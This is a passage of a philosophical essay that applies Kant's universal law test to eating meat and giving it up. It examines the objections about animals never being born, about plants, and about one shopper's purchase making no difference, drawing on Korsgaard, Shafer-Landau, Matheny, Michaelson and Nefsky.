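The hunter may kill the deer only if a deer has a weaker claim to its life than a person has. Kant would not let a drowning man save himself by pushing another off a plank. If the deer's claim were as strong as that of the man on the plank, the hunter would have to starve. Kant avoids this conclusion by counting the deer as a thing. Korsgaard cannot count it as a thing, and she also rejects the idea that people matter absolutely more than animals. She could perhaps answer that Parker, the boy Dudley killed in the lifeboat, was a fellow lawmaker who could hold Dudley to a law they shared, whereas a deer cannot hold a hunter to one.

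### Giving up meat

If everyone with enough other food gave up meat to reduce suffering, they would achieve this purpose far better than one person could, and they would still have enough to eat. Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) estimates that farmland would shrink from 4.1 billion hectares to 1 billion if everyone gave up animal products. Farmers would have to grow more beans, peas and lentils, and people would need vitamin B12 supplements. With these changes, the law would threaten nobody's health. It doesn't apply to people who cannot live without meat, because the maxim doesn't describe their circumstances.

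The abstinence maxim therefore passes both steps, assuming farms would stop breeding animals that nobody wanted to eat. But passing shows only that an act is permissible. The pleasure maxim passes too, so the universal law test alone permits both eating meat and giving it up.

### The animals that would never exist

According to a popular argument, the abstinence maxim fails the test because it would defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it. If everyone became vegetarian, farmers would stop breeding pigs and chickens, and there would soon be hardly any left to spare.

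Bradley used the same reasoning against "succour the poor", and the same reply works here. The abstainer wants less suffering, and a pig that is never born does not suffer. The law would defeat her purpose only if she had given up meat to increase the number of pigs, which is an unlikely reason.

A more serious version of the argument is that a world without farm animals would lack many pleasant lives. It partly resembles the utilitarian view, described in a New York Review of Books review of Korsgaard's work, that one contented animal can replace another. A utilitarian could well regret the closing of a good farm if nobody replaced its animals. But this reasoning concerns total happiness and doesn't show a contradiction in anyone's will. It also applies only to animals whose lives are good on the whole, so it doesn't justify keeping chickens in crowded sheds. And it leaves out whatever would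 live on the farmland instead, since forests and other habitats could return to much of it.

We also cannot owe it to a pig to bring it into existence, because if we don't, there is no pig to owe anything to. Breeding a pig does not obviously entitle the farmer to kill it either, since parents give their children life and nobody thinks this entitles them to kill their children.

### What about plants?

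Another popular argument is that a ban on killing for food would cover plants, so everyone who obeyed it would starve. This is a good objection to one maxim, that of never killing *any* living thing for food. Nobody could rationally will that as a law, since people have to eat to pursue any end at all.

The abstainer's maxim is different because it concerns suffering, and as far as anyone can tell, carrots don't suffer. If somebody discovered that carrots feel pain, she would have to reconsider eating them, but her principle would be the same.

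In a passage that Amirehtesham quotes, Kant groups "vegetables and domestic animals" together as human products that people may use, wear out or destroy. But he still thought cruelty to animals worse than wantonly destroying plants.

Anyone who wants to spare plants has a good reason to give up beef. Cattle return only about 2% of the calories in their feed as meat, according to Our World in Data, and 41% of the world's cereals go to feeding animals. If everyone ate only plants, the world would need less cropland as well as less pasture. Hill farmers have a better case for raising animals, since two-thirds of pasture is unsuitable for growing crops and grass usually survives grazing, but they can hardly defend grazing as a way to spare plants.

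### One shopper among millions

Unlike a false promise, giving up meat clearly achieves its purpose only if many people do it, so an individual shopper may wonder why she should bother.

Shafer-Landau (1994), in *Vegetarianism, Causation and Ethical Theory*, accepts that factory farming is wrong but denies that this makes it wrong to buy its products. The strong version of his main argument, which he calls the Inefficacy Argument, is that an ordinary purchase makes no difference to any animal. A shop's manager may not notice that one customer has stopped buying steak. Even if he does, he may be unable to order less, because butchers buy beef by the side. The animal would have died in the same way whether or not the customer bought the steak.

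Shafer-Landau objects that, on this version, if each of fifty million consumers contributes nothing to the suffering on farms, then together they also contribute nothing, which is absurd. He therefore considers a weaker version, in which each consumer has a tiny share of the responsibility. Americans spent 122.7 billion dollars on meat in 1989. Someone who spent 2,500 dollars a year had about two hundred-millionths of the responsibility, or about half that if farmers as a group are as much to blame as consumers. Shafer-Landau knows of no other case in which such a small share in the harm done by a loose group obliges a person to leave it.

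Matheny (2002) offers a consequentialist reply in *Expected utility, contributory causation, and vegetarianism*, arguing that utilitarians must decide by expected results because they cannot know the actual ones. Suppose a supermarket orders another 25 chickens each time it sells 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average she causes one more chicken to be ordered. Mark Budolfson rejects the general claim that one person's expected effect equals the average effect of everyone doing the same. If the supermarket always orders too many chickens and throws some away, for example, one sale is less likely to change its next order. Matheny's argument shows that a small chance of making a difference can matter, but it doesn't establish that every purchase has the same chance as the one in his example.

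### Does universalising help?

Kant's test seems to avoid the worry that one person's act makes no difference, because a liar cannot excuse himself by saying that one lie will not destroy the practice of promising. Michaelson's *A Kantian Response to Futility Worries?* examines whether a Kantian can argue the same way about meat. The Kantian would first show that we cannot coherently will that everyone buy meat, and then conclude that no individual may buy it, whatever difference one purchase makes.

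The pleasure maxim passes the test, so the first step needs an argument. Shafer-Landau imagines someone who wants farm animals to stop suffering and therefore doesn't want everyone to buy meat. If she buys it herself, she makes an exception in her own favour. But this argument applies only to people who already care about animals. A man who doesn't care can will that everyone buy meat, and it would be odd if the test permitted him to buy it but forbade her to.

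Shafer-Landau's own objection is that she can make her maxim conditional, so that she gives up meat only if enough others do so to reduce the suffering. This condition really would change what she does, so the maxim isn't tailored like nshepperd's. If everyone adopted it, they might all give up meat together, or they might all go on eating it while each waited for the others to begin. On the practical reading, a maxim fails only if its law defeats its purpose. This law might well achieve her purpose, so a Kantian who complains that it doesn't guarantee what she wants hasn't shown that her maxim fails.

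Michaelson takes the missing first step from Korsgaard, who holds that killing animals for food shows disrespect for the animal nature we share with them. Michaelson grants that this is a plausible account of what we should do collectively. But it is harder to apply to a shopper who knows that her purchase will almost certainly make no difference and that the meat will otherwise go to waste. If she buys it to minimise waste, it is hard to say that she shows disrespect for the animal, and leaving its body to rot might seem worse.

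Her purpose matters because people can do the same thing with very different intentions. Michaelson's example is a general who bombs a factory beside a school. He may do it because the factory is important to the enemy, or because the children's deaths will demoralise their parents. The results are the same, but many people think bombing for the second reason is much worse.

Michaelson suggests the Kantian could reply that, in a society like ours, buying something implicitly endorses the way it was made. A customer who says she knew nothing about conditions on the farm ought to have known, and one who knows her purchase changes nothing still endorses those conditions. But in a society where purchases carried no such meaning, nobody would think it hypocritical to wear a fur coat to a rally against fur, and a shopper could buy meat to prevent waste without endorsing anything. The Kantian can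 therefore forbid buying meat only in societies relevantly like ours, a limit Michaelson finds disappointing.

The waste maxim is less of a threat than it appears, because few shoppers act on it. Someone who would not buy unsold cabbages to save them from the bin, or who would leave the meat if she disliked the taste, is buying it for pleasure. The maxim is also less coherent than it looks if a shopper's concern about waste is that animals should not die for nothing. If everyone bought surplus meat for that reason, shops would sell out and have no reason to order less. A person who takes meat that a shop has already thrown away escapes these objections, but a Kantian could reasonably let her eat it.

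The argument's dependence on society is also less of a problem than Michaelson suggests. A duty not to insult people can hold everywhere, even though what counts as an insult varies between countries. A more serious weakness is that, on this reply, the wrong consists in what a purchase expresses, whereas the obvious objection to factory farming is what happens to the animals.

Shafer-Landau proposes a principle with the same weakness: we must refuse even symbolic support to essentially cruel practices when an alternative at a similar cost is readily available. The principle explains why most people would refuse soap made from the bodies of concentration camp victims, even though refusing it could no longer help anyone. He finds it attractive but is unsure what justifies it. Hereth is more confident, and in *Animals and Causal Impotence* (2016) defends two principles on which buying the products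 of such practices is wrong even if it causes no further suffering.

Korsgaard answers the futility problem by focusing on the animal being eaten. In her 2018 book, she says that what matters is how you are related to that particular creature when you eat her, and that you are treating her as a mere means. Reviewing the book, Bob Fischer objected that the animal was dead long before the customer chose anything. If the customer paid for any animal's death, it was the death of a later animal. The farmer certainly used the animal, but eating part of an animal's body is not obviously a way of using the animal, especially as animals have no wishes about their remains.

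Fischer is right that the customer did not cause this animal's death. But we blame someone who buys a stolen bicycle for profiting from the theft, even though he did not cause it either. The comparison is imperfect, because the bicycle's owner is still there to claim it back, but it suggests that people can do wrong by taking advantage of a wrong that is already over. This applies to eating meat only if killing the animal was wrong, which the universal law test has not shown.

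Some people think a theory need not condemn a single purchase. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever I do, pretending to cooperate with them is pointless, and a theory that excuses me is sensible. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, considers the problem more important and says that Kantians cannot avoid asking whether one person's act makes a difference. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) holds that we first need to explain how a single act can help to bring about the result, and can then add other moral considerations.

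Her point applies to the abstinence maxim, whose purpose is to reduce suffering. If a vegetarian became convinced that her shopping had no effect on suffering, she would have a reason to try something that might, such as campaigning for stricter farming laws. If she kept refusing meat because she wanted no part in what farms do, she would have a new purpose and therefore a different maxim.
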